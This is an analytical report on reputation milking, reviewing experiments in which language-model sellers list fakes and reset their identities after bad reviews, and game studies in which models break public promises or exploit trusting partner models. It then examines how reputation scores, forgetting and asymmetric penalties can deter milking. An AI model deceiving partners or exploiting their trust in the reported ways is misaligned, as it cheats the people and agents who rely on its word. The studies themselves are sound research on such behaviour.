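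The wording of the other questions also causes problems. In the question about early rounds, Lei and colleagues told sellers that the market had just opened, but they asked it in all ten rounds. In the question about identity resets, they told every seller that it had committed fraud and received many bad reviews, whether or not this was true. They explicitly called the exploitative choice dishonest only in the question about delayed ratings, which had the lowest rate. That low rate may reflect the wording as much as the sellers' interest in the opportunity.

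The number of fakes is also uncertain. Alongside the answers to these questions, Lei and colleagues report about 132 fakes per run, or 26 per cent of all products listed. In their comparison with staked guarantees, they report 46 per run for a market that also had only ratings. These figures must come from different runs or settings, and the gap is a reason not to treat either as a stable rate at which GPT-4o cheats.

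### Staked guarantees

In another version of the market, a seller could back a product's label with a *stake*, money it would lose if the label proved false. The stake was $8 for a product advertised as high-quality. A buyer who received something worse could pay $1 to challenge the label and would then receive the stake.

A seller earned 6 from a fake sold with a guarantee if nobody challenged it, but lost 2 if somebody did. If p is the chance of a challenge, the seller earned 6 − 8p on average, which is less than the 4 from an honest sale whenever p is above 1/4. This penalty does not depend on future sales, so it is as large in the last round as in the first.

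| Average per run | Ratings only | Ratings and guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes sold | 45.8 | 14.0 |
| Genuine high-quality products sold | 216.0 | 364.6 |
| Sellers' total profit | 1,234 | 1,625 |
| Buyers' total gain | 776 | 1,485 |

With guarantees, there was much less cheating and both sides gained. Sales of genuine high-quality products stayed high in every round and did not decline towards the end. Each version was run only five times, and the number of fakes varied widely between runs, but the improvement in profits was large compared with the variation.

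However, the guarantees may have worked for a different reason than the formula suggests. They were optional, and buyers bought every product with or without one, so a seller could have sold fakes without guarantees and kept the full profit of 6. Lei and colleagues acknowledge that this was the most profitable strategy. The sellers may have expected buyers to avoid products without guarantees, or the description of the penalties may have made them think more about honesty. A market where buyers refused products without guarantees would be a better test of the stake itself.

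Lei and colleagues then gave the sellers bad news through a shared message channel, to see whether financial pressure would lead them to cheat.

| News given to sellers | Fakes per run, ratings only | Fakes per run, with guarantees |
|---|---|---|
| Platform fees have risen | 7.4 | 0.0 |
| A loan payment is due | 9.6 | 1.0 |
| Competitors have cut their prices | 9.8 | 8.0 |

Guarantees did little to reduce the number of fakes after sellers received news of a price war. Lei and colleagues suggest that pressure on profit margins made honesty less attractive. But prices and costs had not changed, so the sellers were reacting to the message and not to lower profits. The number of fakes also varied so much across the price-war runs that the guarantees' weaker effect could be partly due to chance.

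The pressure did not increase cheating overall. Even with ratings alone, there were at most about 10 fakes per run, compared with 46 in the market without bad news. The sellers could exchange messages only in the runs with bad news, which may explain the drop. The effects of messages and bad news therefore cannot be separated.

### Do models exploit trust, rebuild it and exploit it again?

The market shows some signs of the second half of a cycle, in which sellers try to restore a damaged reputation. When ratings were the only constraint on them, the sellers often reasoned about how to recover from bad reviews and rebuild trust. Together they also reset their identities about 11 times per run, or roughly once per seller. The prompt told them to take exactly one action per round, so a seller that reset its identity probably made no sales that round.

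A seller that cheats, receives bad ratings and then behaves well may have learned not to cheat. To tell whether it was milking its reputation, we would need to know whether it cheated again after its ratings recovered. Lei and colleagues report only market-wide averages, which do not show this.

A cycle also requires partners who trust a restored record, and Tewolde and colleagues found little such trust. In their reputation games, each player met a random partner in every round and could see what that partner had done in the previous three rounds. After each round, the game had an 80 per cent chance of continuing.

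Scores run from 0 per cent (the payoff when everyone defects) to 100 per cent (the payoff when everyone cooperates). The models scored 59 per cent when they kept the same partner, but 32 per cent when they changed partners and relied on records. When they could also see how their partner's earlier partners had behaved, the score fell to 23 per cent.

The models even cooperated less with a partner that had cooperated in the previous round than with one that had no history. A good record therefore earned little trust that an agent could exploit. The players also did not know which round would be last and could not choose their partners, so these games could not test whether models defect when they know the game is about to end or whether a good record attracts victims.

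Milking would not have been profitable against careful partners. In the prisoner's dilemma that Tewolde and colleagues used, betraying a cooperator gains 1 extra point. If later partners defect against anyone who has betrayed a partner in the last three rounds, a player that cooperates for the next three rounds to repair its record earns 0 in each instead of 2. Allowing for the chance that the game ends first, the expected loss is 2 × (0.8 + 0.64 + 0.512), or about 3.9 points. A model that accounted for this loss would have stayed honest, so a lack of milking here would not show that it was unwilling to milk.

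The models may not have made this kind of calculation. In further tests with the prisoner's dilemma, they tended to cooperate more when the game was likely to end sooner. An agent that cared about its reputation only for future profits should cooperate less in such games.

Shi and colleagues studied trust over ten-round games. In each round, a model planned privately, publicly announced what it would do, and then acted. It then rated how much it trusted each other player, and it saw these ratings when making its next plan. The models were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.6 and Llama 4 Maverick, and Shi and colleagues ran each combination of game and group 20 times.

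In groups of identical models, the models more often broke their promises at first and kept them later than the reverse. We would expect them to keep their promises at first and break them later if they were building trust in order to exploit it.

| Game and model | Promises broken in round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Restaurant bill, Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 6% | 22% | 21% |
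| Contributions to a shared fund, Claude Opus 4.6 | 100% | 17% | 6% | 8% |
| Contributions to a shared fund, GPT-5.2 | 97% | 62% | 11% | 5% |
| Finding a volunteer, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 19% | 36% | 33% |

In the first three cases, the models lied in round 1 and then became much more honest. They did not always cooperate, though. In the restaurant game, the Claude models kept ordering the expensive dish but usually announced it truthfully.

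The volunteer game looks more like milking, because GPT-5.2 broke more promises as the game went on. In this game, everyone loses 5 if nobody volunteers. If somebody does, each volunteer gets 0 and everyone else gets 1. But the models were not carrying out a profitable plan to exploit trust. Only 4.5 per cent of the broken promises followed a private plan to break them, and the models' average payoff fell from −0.12 in round 1 to −1.53 in round 10.

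In other games, most broken promises were part of a private plan, and in the games with the most deception more than 90 per cent were. But these plans covered only the current round. The prompt also required the model to state separately what it would do and what it would announce, which may have suggested that the two could differ. The printed prompts do not include the number of rounds, so the lack of a rise in round 10 is no evidence against endgame defection.

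Models can also exploit trust they haven't earned. In the restaurant game, when a single Claude Opus 4.6 made its announcement before four Llama models, it gained an average of 5.99 per round, while each Llama gained 1.95. Llama tended to treat announcements as commitments and ordered the cheap dish when others promised to do so. The gap was there from the first round, so Claude did not need to build trust through good behaviour first.

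These studies show models carrying out separate parts of the cycle, such as cheating, repairing a reputation and exploiting a trusting partner, but do not show that any model combined them. This is only weak evidence that models would not combine them, because good ratings brought no extra trade in the market, and partners in the reputation games gave little credit for a good record.

### Honest on small deals, dishonest on large ones

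The evidence on value imbalance is weaker still. The 23 per cent result from Lei and colleagues is a poor measure of it, because they asked whether a seller would cut its prices to gain a high score quickly, which many honest new businesses do. The exploitative answer added only that the seller might "potentially" use the score later, and it did not mention cheating on larger deals.

Sellers in the market could not change prices, but they could in effect offer a discount by labelling a high-quality product as low-quality. They would lose 1 on the sale, while the buyer would get a bargain and probably leave a good rating. No seller did this in the runs that compared ratings with guarantees, where every product sold was either honestly labelled or a fake.

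A seller could also have earned good ratings on honest $3 products and then sold fakes for $8, since each rating counted equally. The average run contained 95 honest low-quality sales and 46 fakes, which is consistent with this strategy, but the totals do not show whether the same sellers made both kinds of sale or whether the honest sales came first. Sellers did not need good ratings to sell fakes, because buyers bought from everyone.

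Affonso's games do not fill this gap. The reward for betraying a cooperator ranged from 4 to 7 points across the four versions of the prisoner's dilemma, but it stayed the same in every round of a game, so a model never had to decide whether to protect its reputation on a small deal or exploit it on a large one.

To test this, an experimenter could give a language-model seller a series of ordinary orders and then, at an unannounced point, one that is 20 times as large. Buyers would have to refuse sellers with poor ratings, so that early honesty had value. In half of the runs, the seller would be told at the start that a large order might come. If it cheated on the large order whether or not it had been told, it would be responding to the size of the temptation. If it was also more honest on the small orders when it had been told, this would be evidence that it was building trust in order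 to exploit it.

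## Does giving more weight to recent conduct prevent milking?

Giving more weight to recent conduct does not by itself prevent reputation milking. It limits how many betrayals in a row a good record can offset, but it also lets a betrayer rebuild its reputation faster.

Engineers who design reputation systems often make older acts count for less, which they call *forgetting*, so that old good deeds cannot offset new betrayals. Economists often find that forgetting lets a betrayer start over, as in Liu's cycles. The two groups have different kinds of record in mind, and the effect of a longer memory depends on how the record combines good and bad acts.

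### Why a longer memory can help or hurt a milker

Suppose a marketplace scores each agent by a *lifetime average*, the share of its acts that were good, and sets the minimum score for selection at 0.8. An agent with 1,000 good acts can betray 250 partners and still score exactly 0.8, while an agent with 100 good acts can betray only 25. Counting older acts helps the milker here, because every four past good acts offset one new betrayal.

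Many systems use a close relative of this average, the *beta reputation score*, which Jøsang and Ismail (2002) proposed. With g good and b bad acts on record, the score is (g + 1)/(g + b + 2). A newcomer starts at 0.5, and the score approaches the lifetime average as the record grows. ElSalamouny et al. (2009) point out that the score is based on a static model, in which each agent behaves well with a fixed probability. A milker doesn't fit this model because it plans to behave worse once it is trusted.

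Suppose instead that buyers refuse any seller that has betrayed someone in the last K rounds, however many good acts it has. In the earlier trust game, a seller earned 4 from an honest sale and 6 from cheating. On an order k times the usual size, a seller gains an extra 2k by cheating, then loses 4 a round for K rounds. Even a perfectly patient seller stays honest only if K is at least k/2, so under this rule a longer memory always deters more. An order 20 times the usual size requires a memory of at least 10 rounds, and one 200 times the usual size requires at least 100.

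Giving more weight to recent conduct is therefore useful where good acts can offset bad ones, as in most rating systems. It is harmful where a single visible betrayal is enough to exclude an agent.

### How a recency-weighted score works

The simplest way to favour recent conduct is to update the score after every act by the rule

new score = (1 − λ) × old score + λ × latest act,

where a good act counts 1 and a betrayal 0. The update weight λ is the share of the new score that comes from the latest act. Each later act multiplies the influence of an earlier one by 1 − λ, so an act loses half its influence after about seven more acts if λ = 0.1, and after about two if λ = 0.3.

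An agent that starts with a perfect score of 1 and betrays everyone it meets will see its score fall as follows.

| | λ = 0.1 | λ = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Score after one betrayal | 0.90 | 0.70 |
| Score after two betrayals | 0.81 | 0.49 |
| Score after three betrayals | 0.73 | 0.34 |
| Betrayals before a bar of 0.8 excludes it | 3 | 1 |
| Good acts it then needs to reach 0.8 again | 3 | 2 |

Either weight works much better than the lifetime average, under which an agent with 1,000 good acts could betray 251 partners before being excluded. But the higher weight also lets an agent recover its reputation faster.

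The beta score with forgetting works in almost the same way. According to *Reputation as Community Memory for the Agentic Web* (Chard, Ellerm and colleagues, 2026), the original version already included a rule that multiplies all earlier evidence by a fixed factor whenever a new rating arrives. If that factor is 0.9, the total weight of the evidence settles at 10, and each new act supplies a tenth of it. This is the rule above with λ = 0.1, except that the beta score also adds one imaginary good act and one imaginary bad act.

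Those two imaginary acts matter when forgetting is fast. With a factor of 0.7, the total weight of the real evidence never exceeds 3.33, so even a perfect agent can't score above 4.33/5.33, or about 0.81. A designer who speeds up forgetting without lowering the score required for trust may exclude almost everyone.

### How much betrayal a bar permits

Over time, the update weight has surprisingly little influence on how often an agent can betray its partners without losing their trust. To see why, write s for the score before an act and x for the act itself, which is 1 or 0. The rule says that each act changes the score by λ(x − s). Consider a full cycle, after which the score is back where it started. The changes add up to zero, so the sum of all the x's must equal the sum of all the s's. Dividing by the number of rounds gives

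share of good acts = average score over the cycle.

An agent that always keeps its score at or above the bar s\* has an average score of at least s\*, so it can betray in at most a fraction 1 − s\* of rounds, regardless of the weight λ. With a bar of 0.8, the limit is one round in five, the same as under a lifetime average.

An agent can get close to this limit if λ is small. It betrays whenever doing so would leave its score at or above the bar, and otherwise behaves well. Its score then stays between s\* and s\* + λ, so it betrays in at least 1 − s\* − λ of rounds. With a bar of 0.8 and λ = 0.01, it betrays in between 19 and 20 per cent of rounds. With the same bar and λ = 0.1, it can betray in one round out of seven, or 14 per cent.

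If λ is greater than 1 − s\*, a single betrayal takes even an agent with a perfect score below the bar. Every betrayal then interrupts the agent's access to trusting partners. Whether this deters the agent depends on how much it loses during the interruption.

The weight on recent conduct also determines how many times in a row the agent can betray others before it is excluded. With a bar of 0.8, an agent with a perfect score can commit 23 consecutive betrayals if λ = 0.01, but only three if λ = 0.1. A shorter burst reduces the damage from an agent that plans to leave, even when the long-run limit is the same.

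### How long does a betrayal have to hurt?

In the earlier record-window example, honesty pays 3 on a large deal and 1 on a small one, while cheating on a large deal pays 8. To deter a patient seller, a betrayal must lead to at least three small deals.

Suppose buyers offer large deals to sellers whose recency-weighted score is at or above the bar. The next table shows how many good acts a seller who started with a perfect score needs to regain large deals after one betrayal.

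| Update weight λ | Bar of 0.8 | Bar of 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.3 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 3 |
| 0.7 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1 | 1 |

With a bar of 0.8 for large deals, no update weight λ prevents milking. After a betrayal and n good acts, the score is λ(1 − λ)ⁿ below 1. For n = 2, this shortfall peaks at about 0.15, when λ = 1/3, so two good acts always restore the seller's access to large deals. With a bar of 0.9, any weight between about 0.14 and 0.58 requires at least three good acts and makes honesty the best choice for a patient seller. With a lower weight, a betrayal barely reduces the score, and with a higher one, a few good acts make up for it.

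Raising the weight can increase the harm to buyers even as it makes milking less profitable. With a bar of 0.8 and λ = 0.1, a seller can cheat in one round out of seven without losing any large deals. It averages 3.7 a round, compared with 3 for constant honesty. With λ = 0.3, the seller can repeat a cycle of one betrayal, two honest small deals and one honest large deal. Its average falls to 3.25, but it cheats in one round out of four and on half of its large deals.

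A strict bar also hurts honest sellers. Suppose an honest seller's work goes wrong 5 per cent of the time through no fault of its own, the bar is 0.9 and λ = 0.2. Any failure in its last four acts keeps its score below the bar, so it gets small deals in at least 18.5 per cent of rounds and loses about 12 per cent of its income. A lifetime average would settle at 0.95 and almost never fall below the bar.

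### What the best strategy against a score looks like

In *Macau*, Hazard and Singh used a computer program to find an agent's best conduct under several existing reputation scores. In each round, the agent decided whether to do its partner a favour, which gave the partner more than the agent lost. The better the agent's reputation, the more it could expect in return. For each starting reputation, the program tried every sequence of favours and refusals over a limited number of rounds and kept the most profitable one.

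Hazard and Singh then compared the agent's reputation before and after its best move. A reputation that this move leaves unchanged is a *fixed point*. In the milking cycle, an agent above the fixed point may use up some of its reputation by giving poor service, while an agent below it behaves well until its reputation recovers.

Agents did best against the beta score by repeatedly building up a reputation and then exploiting it. When rewards rose only in proportion to the score, agents did no favours and used up the reputation they had. The beta score was often slow to correct, with about 90 per cent of an agent's distance from the fixed point remaining after each step. For a score that estimates the agent's discount factor, or patience, usually less than 10 per cent remained. In this model, an agent's patience largely determines how it will behave.

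However, Hazard and Singh mostly used discount factors of 0.8 or less. At 0.8, the first 14 rounds account for about 95 per cent of the value of all future rounds, so the program could stop searching there. A more patient agent would have needed a much longer search. The results are therefore weak evidence about the most patient milkers, which lose less by taking longer to build trust.

### Slow news and late betrayals

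Forgetting might also help when news travels slowly. Sirur and Muller, in *The Reputation Lag Attack*, modelled users who tell one another about an agent's acts at random times. If users give old and recent acts the same weight, the most damaging attacker always behaves well first, waits for the good reports to spread, and then cheats as often as it can before users refuse to deal with it. Good reports never lose their value, so the attacker has no reason to delay earning them.

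With forgetting, an attacker's good reports lose weight while it waits. Sirur (2022), in a thesis summary also called *The Reputation Lag Attack*, notes that the proof of the best order assumes no forgetting, and suggests that scores with forgetting "may be somewhat more resistant". There is reason for caution, because in Sirur's simulations a fast enough attacker had to wait only about as long as one good report took to spread before it could cheat as often as the system allowed. Forgetting would have to be fast enough that good reports lost much of their weight in that time, and it would then also weaken warnings about betrayals before everyone had heard them.

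Faster communication has no such drawback. Sirur and Muller prove that more communication between users never helps the attacker on average. Sirur also suggests limiting how many deals an agent can make at once, which reduces what it can take before warnings reach other users.

*Adaptive Trust Consensus for Blockchain IoT* (Padia, Vaidya and Mangrulkar, 2025) tests learned defences and shows how badly a trust system can fail against late betrayal, though it does not show whether forgetting would have helped. Its simulated network has 16 devices, which choose committees to approve transactions. Five are attackers. In one attack, they behaved perfectly for 25 training episodes and then began to undermine the honest devices' trust scores.

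Padia and colleagues tested three reinforcement-learning defences for the network. They measured how well the trust scores separated attackers from honest devices using *F1*, which runs from 0 to 1 and is high only if a system catches most attackers and rarely flags honest devices. Against the late attack, the defences scored 0.16, 0.16 and 0.11. Labelling all 16 devices as attackers would have scored 0.48. All three defences had perfect scores against an attack in which devices sent conflicting messages.

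Padia and colleagues blame trust systems that emphasize recent behaviour and lack a long memory. But their own trust score, a beta score, does not discount evidence by age. It cuts an agent's good evidence only after confirmed malicious behaviour. The attackers also lowered honest devices' scores directly, so much of the failure came from false accusations rather than the attackers' good records. The defences could change only the share of devices on the committee, not the rule for updating trust. Each result comes from a single random seed. The experiment therefore gives reason to worry about late betrayal, but it doesn't show whether forgetting should be faster or slower.

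### Forgetting by the calendar

The scores described so far change only when the agent acts, so an agent can repair its score only by good conduct. If a system instead discounts evidence as days pass, an agent can repair its score by waiting.

Chard and colleagues built such a system, Cairn, in which AI agents rate the tools, data sources and other agents they have used. It keeps a beta score in which evidence loses half its weight every three days. Cairn also reports a confidence level for each score, and pulls scores based on little evidence towards 0.5. They chose this design partly because online services change, so old ratings may no longer describe them.

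Under their formulas, a betrayer that has just received bad ratings with a total weight of 20, and has no good ratings that still count, scores about 0.10. If nobody uses it for 15 days, its score rises to 0.48, close to the 0.50 it would get by starting over under a new identity. A buyer can still see that the evidence is thin, because the reported confidence has fallen to 0.17, and Cairn by default does not recommend agents with confidence below 0.3.

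The formulas also penalize honest agents with little business. An agent that gets one perfect rating a day can never score above about 0.72, while one that gets ten a day can reach 0.95. A minimum score of 0.8 would exclude the first agent because it gets too few ratings.

Simulations by Chard and colleagues included agents that answered correctly for a while and then always answered wrongly. The system caught 95 per cent of them within the planned run and the rest when the run continued. Users chose agents with probability proportional to their scores, so an agent with a bad score received few requests. As its bad ratings aged and counted for less, users returned to it, and it gave more wrong answers and was caught again.

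That cycle comes from the score's recovery and not from a strategy, since the agents never resumed good behaviour. A milker would do better because it could answer correctly when users returned, gain their confidence and wait for a valuable request before betraying them again.

Excluding low-scoring agents completely causes a different problem. In simulations with agents that always answered wrongly, Chard and colleagues compared three ways of choosing which agents to use.

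| How users chose agents | F1 for detecting the bad agents |
|---|---|
| at random | 1.00 |
| with probability proportional to score | 0.94 |
| only above a minimum score and confidence | 0.07 |

Under the strict minimum, users stopped sending requests to low-scoring agents, so the system received no new evidence about whether an excluded agent was dishonest, unlucky or reformed. The low F1 does not mean that users suffered more, because the minimum also kept them away from bad agents.

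### When exclusion traps honest agents

Economists have found a similar trap in markets with long memories. *Bad Reputation under Bounded and Fading Memory* (Sperisen, 2018) studies a mechanic whose customers fear unnecessary repairs. An honest mechanic may then avoid a repair that a car needs because it would look suspicious. If customers can see many past rounds, a bad sign makes the next customers stay away, and the resulting lack of business makes later customers stay away too. Sperisen calls this an "echo". Showing customers fewer rounds avoids the problem only by giving them too little information to affect their decisions.

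Sperisen concludes that no length of memory gives customers useful information without also tempting the mechanic to act against their interests. But *Bad Reputation with Simple Rating Systems* finds that, in the same kind of market, simple ratings based on a limited past can do better than either a full record or no record. So how the system summarizes the past seems to matter, as well as how much of it customers see.

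Permanent records can do even more damage when sellers' quality changes. *Memory and Markets* (Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo, 2021) models a market in which each seller's quality is high or low and changes at random from time to time. Buyers rate every purchase. If the average seller is not worth buying from, keeping all ratings forever eventually destroys the market, even if buyers start with perfect information. Every good seller turns bad at some point and gets a bad rating. From then on, buyers never think it better than the average seller, so nobody buys from it again and it cannot show that it has improved.

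Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo propose deleting bad ratings only after a long enough time, and deleting good ratings sooner or not recording them at all. Long-lasting bad ratings keep poor sellers out of the pool of sellers with no rating. If good ratings last too long, good sellers leave that pool too, and buyers lose interest in those who remain.

Their formula gives the best time to delete a bad rating. Suppose 40 per cent of sellers are good at any time, a good product is worth twice what it costs and a bad one is worth nothing. Each seller can trade about once a week, and its quality is redrawn at random about once every ten weeks. The best policy is then to delete bad ratings after about seven weeks. By then the seller has only a 20 per cent chance of being good, half the market average, but letting it trade again produces information that benefits later buyers.

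In the main model, sellers cannot choose their quality, so a bad rating does not reveal an opportunist. In an extension, sellers can make an effort to raise their chance of being good, and the same policies can still work if this takes little enough effort. But neither version includes a seller that behaves well until its ratings are good and then cheats on purpose. The results explain why bad records should eventually expire when agents change for innocent reasons, but they are not evidence that quick expiry prevents milking.

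Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo note that the economists Ronel Elul and Piero Gottardi recommend the opposite policy for credit markets, in which lenders forget defaults but remember successful repayments forever. In Kovbasyuk and Spagnolo's model, a market with low average quality would break down under that policy. The right policy therefore depends on whether the main problem is that borrowers make too little effort or that buyers learn too little about sellers whose quality changes.

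### When buyers decide whether to punish

A fixed threshold penalizes every agent that falls below it. Buyers who decide for themselves may still trust a seller after seeing a betrayal, and a longer record can make this more likely.

In *Reputation Effects under Short Memories*, Pei (2024) considers buyers who see how many of a seller's last K acts were good, but not their order. Many marketplaces publish similar counts. TMall, a Chinese platform, shows them for the last two weeks, and eBay for the last few months. Each buyer deals with the seller once and does not know how long the seller has been in business. The seller may be a committed type.

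Suppose a patient opportunist betrays one buyer every K rounds. Later buyers see one betrayal in the record and know the seller is an opportunist, but they see only about a 1/K chance that it will betray them this round. If that risk is acceptable, they trust the seller, so it loses nothing by continuing. With a longer record, more buyers see the betrayal, but each has less reason to respond.

Let x be the lowest chance of good conduct at which buyers will trust a seller. In Pei's main example, the critical record length is 1/(1 − x), rounded up, which is five acts when x = 0.8. If buyers see four acts or fewer, a patient seller behaves well in almost every round in every equilibrium. If they see five or more, there is also an equilibrium in which the seller keeps betraying them. As the record gets longer, the share of betrayals in the worst such equilibrium approaches 1 − x, which is one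 in five here. A score with a bar of 0.8 has the same limit, because in both cases the seller cheats as often as its partners will tolerate.

Pei's case for short records depends on honest work costing the seller less when buyers trust the seller, a condition that rules out many opportunities for milking. This can be true of customized goods, which are hard to resell if a distrustful buyer sends them back. Under this condition, Pei proves that a seller with a spotless record never cheats and later restores that record.

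When trust brings larger deals, honesty costs a trusted seller more. In the record-window example, it costs the seller 5 on a large deal and 1 on a small one. Pei shows that the proof can fail in such cases, and a seller may then milk its reputation and rebuild it. Short records are therefore least reliable in markets where a good reputation lets a seller gain the most by cheating. Bad outcomes are also possible when buyers see the exact order of a long enough series of acts.

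Gradual forgetting can weaken deterrence too. *Essays on reputation and repeated games*, a doctoral dissertation, models customers who check randomly chosen past rounds and are less likely to pick older ones. A recency-weighted score has a similar effect because it equals the chance that a customer who checks one past act finds a good one, if each act's chance of being checked is proportional to its weight. If the chance of checking a round falls quickly enough with age, a seller that always gains in the short term by cheating will cheat every time. The dissertation calls this speed requirement "fairly lax" and concludes that ordinary word of mouth may lose old information too quickly to keep sellers honest.

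The same dissertation finds that a long record can have the opposite effect when customers see every recent act up to a fixed age. If the record is long enough, the seller earns exactly what it would earn by committing to good conduct. This result holds only for equilibria that do not change over time and that survive small random changes in payoffs. The result concerns the seller's earnings, so it does not guarantee that every customer gets good service.

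These findings are consistent with the earlier calculation in which a bar of 0.9 and a moderate update weight deterred a patient seller, because that calculation assumed that buyers applied the bar automatically. A platform can enforce the bar automatically by restricting deal size for every agent below it, so that deterrence no longer depends on each buyer's willingness to punish.

### Choosing how much to forget

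If a platform can reliably establish who cheated, and honest agents rarely fail, it should exclude or restrict any agent with a visible betrayal rather than average betrayals against good acts. The betrayal should stay visible long enough that the agent loses more from the restriction than it could gain by cheating on the largest deal it can get. Discounting past betrayals faster would only reduce the penalty for cheating.

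When honest failures are common, excluding everyone with a bad act is too harsh, and the platform needs some kind of average. The bar, s\*, should be as close as practical to the normal success rate of honest agents, because the bar limits the share of betrayals. The update weight should be greater than 1 − s\*, so that one betrayal drops an agent below the bar, but low enough that a few good acts do not repair the damage. In the example with large and small deals, a bar of 0.9 and a weight of 0.2 or 0.3 meet both conditions.

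Some markets cannot meet these conditions. If honest agents succeed only 85 per cent of the time, their scores will usually be below a bar of 0.9, but lowering the bar to 0.8 leaves milking profitable at every update weight in that example. The platform then has to change something else, such as how much deals differ in size or how much bad acts count relative to good ones.

Where agents change for innocent reasons, such as new owners or new software, bad records should expire after about as long as an agent's quality usually takes to change. Excluded agents should be able to earn their way back through small, low-risk jobs, which give the platform fresh evidence and require a betrayer to do honest work to recover. Discounting evidence per act is usually better than discounting it per day, because a betrayer then can't recover just by waiting. Discounting by the day makes more sense for services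 that nobody has used for a long time, provided the platform reports that the evidence is old and does not treat a faded bad record as a clean one.

If buyers set their own trust thresholds, a platform should publish only a few of an agent's recent acts when trust makes honest work cheaper, as in Pei's model. When trust brings larger deals, the platform should enforce a common threshold itself. If news of betrayals travels slowly, the platform should speed up reports and limit how many deals an agent can have open at once before it changes the weight given to recent conduct.

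However much weight a reputation system gives to recent conduct, it cannot protect a buyer whose single order is worth more to the seller than all the seller's later trade. A higher weight lowers the seller's score sooner, but only after the seller has taken the money.

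## Which other scoring rules make milking unprofitable?

Several scoring rules make milking less profitable than a plain recency-weighted score does, but each has a weakness. Some subtract more for a betrayal than they add for a good act, which can deter a patient seller but also hurts honest sellers when buyers wrongly accuse them. Others use an agent's record to limit the size of its deals, so that it cannot earn trust on small deals and then cheat on a huge one. Researchers have mostly tested these rules on cheaters with a fixed strategy, and an agent that plans around the rule may do better.

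### Slow to gain, quick to lose

A plain recency-weighted score gives a good act and a betrayal the same weight. Suppose instead that a good act has weight g and a betrayal has a larger weight b:

after a good act, new score = score + g × (1 − score)

after a betrayal, new score = score − b × score

With g = 0.01 and b = 0.05, a betrayal lowers an agent's score from 0.8 to 0.76, and the agent needs 19 good acts to return to 0.8. If both weights were 0.05, it would need four.

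An agent can stay near the bar s\* as long as its gains and losses cancel out. The share of its acts that can be betrayals is then

g(1 − s\*) / [g(1 − s\*) + b × s\*].

With a bar of 0.8, this share is 20 per cent for equal weights and about 5 per cent for weights of 0.01 and 0.05.

The score falls just as fast when a bad mark is a mistake. If buyers wrongly mark 5 per cent of an honest agent's acts as bad, its score settles near 0.79, just below the bar, whereas equal weights would put it at 0.95. An honest agent falls below the bar at the same share of bad marks as a milker, even if all of its bad marks are false. A platform that wants to limit milkers to betrayals in 5 per cent of their acts must therefore keep false reports below 5 per cent too, for example by checking complaints before it counts them.

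Fewer betrayals do not necessarily make milking unprofitable. In the earlier example with large and small deals, a large deal pays 3 for honesty and 8 for cheating. With weights of 0.01 and 0.05 and a bar of 0.8, a seller can cheat in one round out of 25 without its score falling below the bar. It earns 3.2 a round, more than the 3 it would earn by always being honest.

Larger unequal weights can remove this profit. With g = 0.1 and b = 0.25, one betrayal lowers even a perfect score to 0.75, and the seller needs at least three good acts on small deals to get back to the bar of 0.8. It gains 5 from the betrayal and then loses at least 6, so a patient seller stays honest. With that bar, no single weight for both good and bad acts could make betrayal unprofitable. But if 5 per cent of reports about an honest seller are false, the seller would be below the bar in at least 14 per cent of rounds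 and lose at least 9 per cent of its income.

### Penalties that grow with each relapse

A scoring rule can also penalize a betrayal more if the agent has betrayed before. Salehi-Abari and White (2009), in *Towards Con-resistant Trust Models for Distributed Agent Systems*, studied a confidence trickster that cooperates a fixed number of times, betrays once and repeats the cycle. They first tested it against a model by Yu and Singh, in which trust runs from −1 to 1, and gave a betrayal ten times the weight of a good act (0.5 against 0.05). Tricksters that cooperated 20 or more times per betrayal still ended up trusted.

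In that model, a betrayal by a highly trusted agent doubles its distance from full trust, and each good act shortens the distance by 5 per cent. An agent with a trust value of 0.98 therefore falls only to 0.96, and 14 good acts always make up for the betrayal. Salehi-Abari and White (2010), in *Trust Models and Con-Man Agents*, prove that an agent can exploit any fixed pair of weights in this model. If it knows the weights, it can calculate how many good acts it needs per betrayal:

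ln(1 − b) / ln(1 − g).

To fix this, they change both weights after every betrayal. The version they simulated in 2010 multiplies g by 1 − b, then moves b a tenth of the way towards 1. The next table applies their formula to starting weights of g = 0.05 and b = 0.3.

| Betrayal | Good acts needed to recover, fixed weights | Good acts needed, changing weights |
|---|---|---|
| first | 7 | 13 |
| second | 7 | 26 |
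| third | 7 | 54 |
| fourth | 7 | 122 |
| fifth | 7 | 302 |

Suppose a trusted agent betrays someone, then does so again each time it regains trust. Over 400 deals, it can commit 50 betrayals under fixed weights but only five under changing ones. Under changing weights, it can always regain trust eventually, but each recovery takes longer than the last.

This rule severely penalises honest agents who receive false reports. If 5 per cent of an honest agent's acts are falsely reported as bad, it averages only 19 good acts between reports. That is enough to recover from the first report but not from the second, and its trust then keeps falling. Salehi-Abari and White tested only tricksters. One of these betrayed after every 20 good acts, so it had almost the same share of bad marks as this honest agent. A rule that counts bad marks but ignores deal size would ruin the reputations of both agents.

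A platform could let old relapses expire after a long clean period, but a patient milker could wait that long. Growing penalties do little against an agent that plans only one large betrayal or can return under a new identity.

### Combining current conduct, history and sudden change

Srivatsa, Xiong and Liu (2005), in *TrustGuard*, designed a score specifically for agents that alternate between building a reputation and milking it. Their formula has three parts:

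trust = a × R + h × H + d × (R − H)

R is the agent's average rating in the latest period, and H summarizes its ratings in earlier periods. The difference R − H measures sudden change. The weight d on this difference is larger when conduct gets worse than when it improves, so trust falls faster than it rises.

In one simulation, Srivatsa and colleagues set a = 0.2 and h = 0.8, with d = 0.2 for falls and 0.05 for rises. With these settings, an agent with a perfect history that suddenly gets only bad ratings drops from a trust of 1 to 0.6 in one period, while one with a wholly bad history that suddenly gets only good ratings rises from 0 to 0.25. Srivatsa and colleagues advise making d for falls larger than h, but here it was smaller, so the simulation did not test the rule at its strictest.

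They also propose a pessimistic way to calculate H, which weights each past period by the inverse of its rating. Nine periods rated 1 and one rated 0.1 would give an H of 0.53, compared with 0.91 for a plain average.

The simulated attackers switched between good and bad conduct every ten periods. To measure how hard the score was to exploit, Srivatsa and colleagues calculated how far an attacker's conduct exceeded its trust value on average. They call this the attacker's cost, since it represents good work that earned no trust. The cost was close to zero under a simple score. Under TrustGuard, it depended heavily on how many past periods H covered:

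| Periods in H | Attacker's cost, relative to ten periods |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.63 |
| 10 | 1 |
| 15 | 3.02 |

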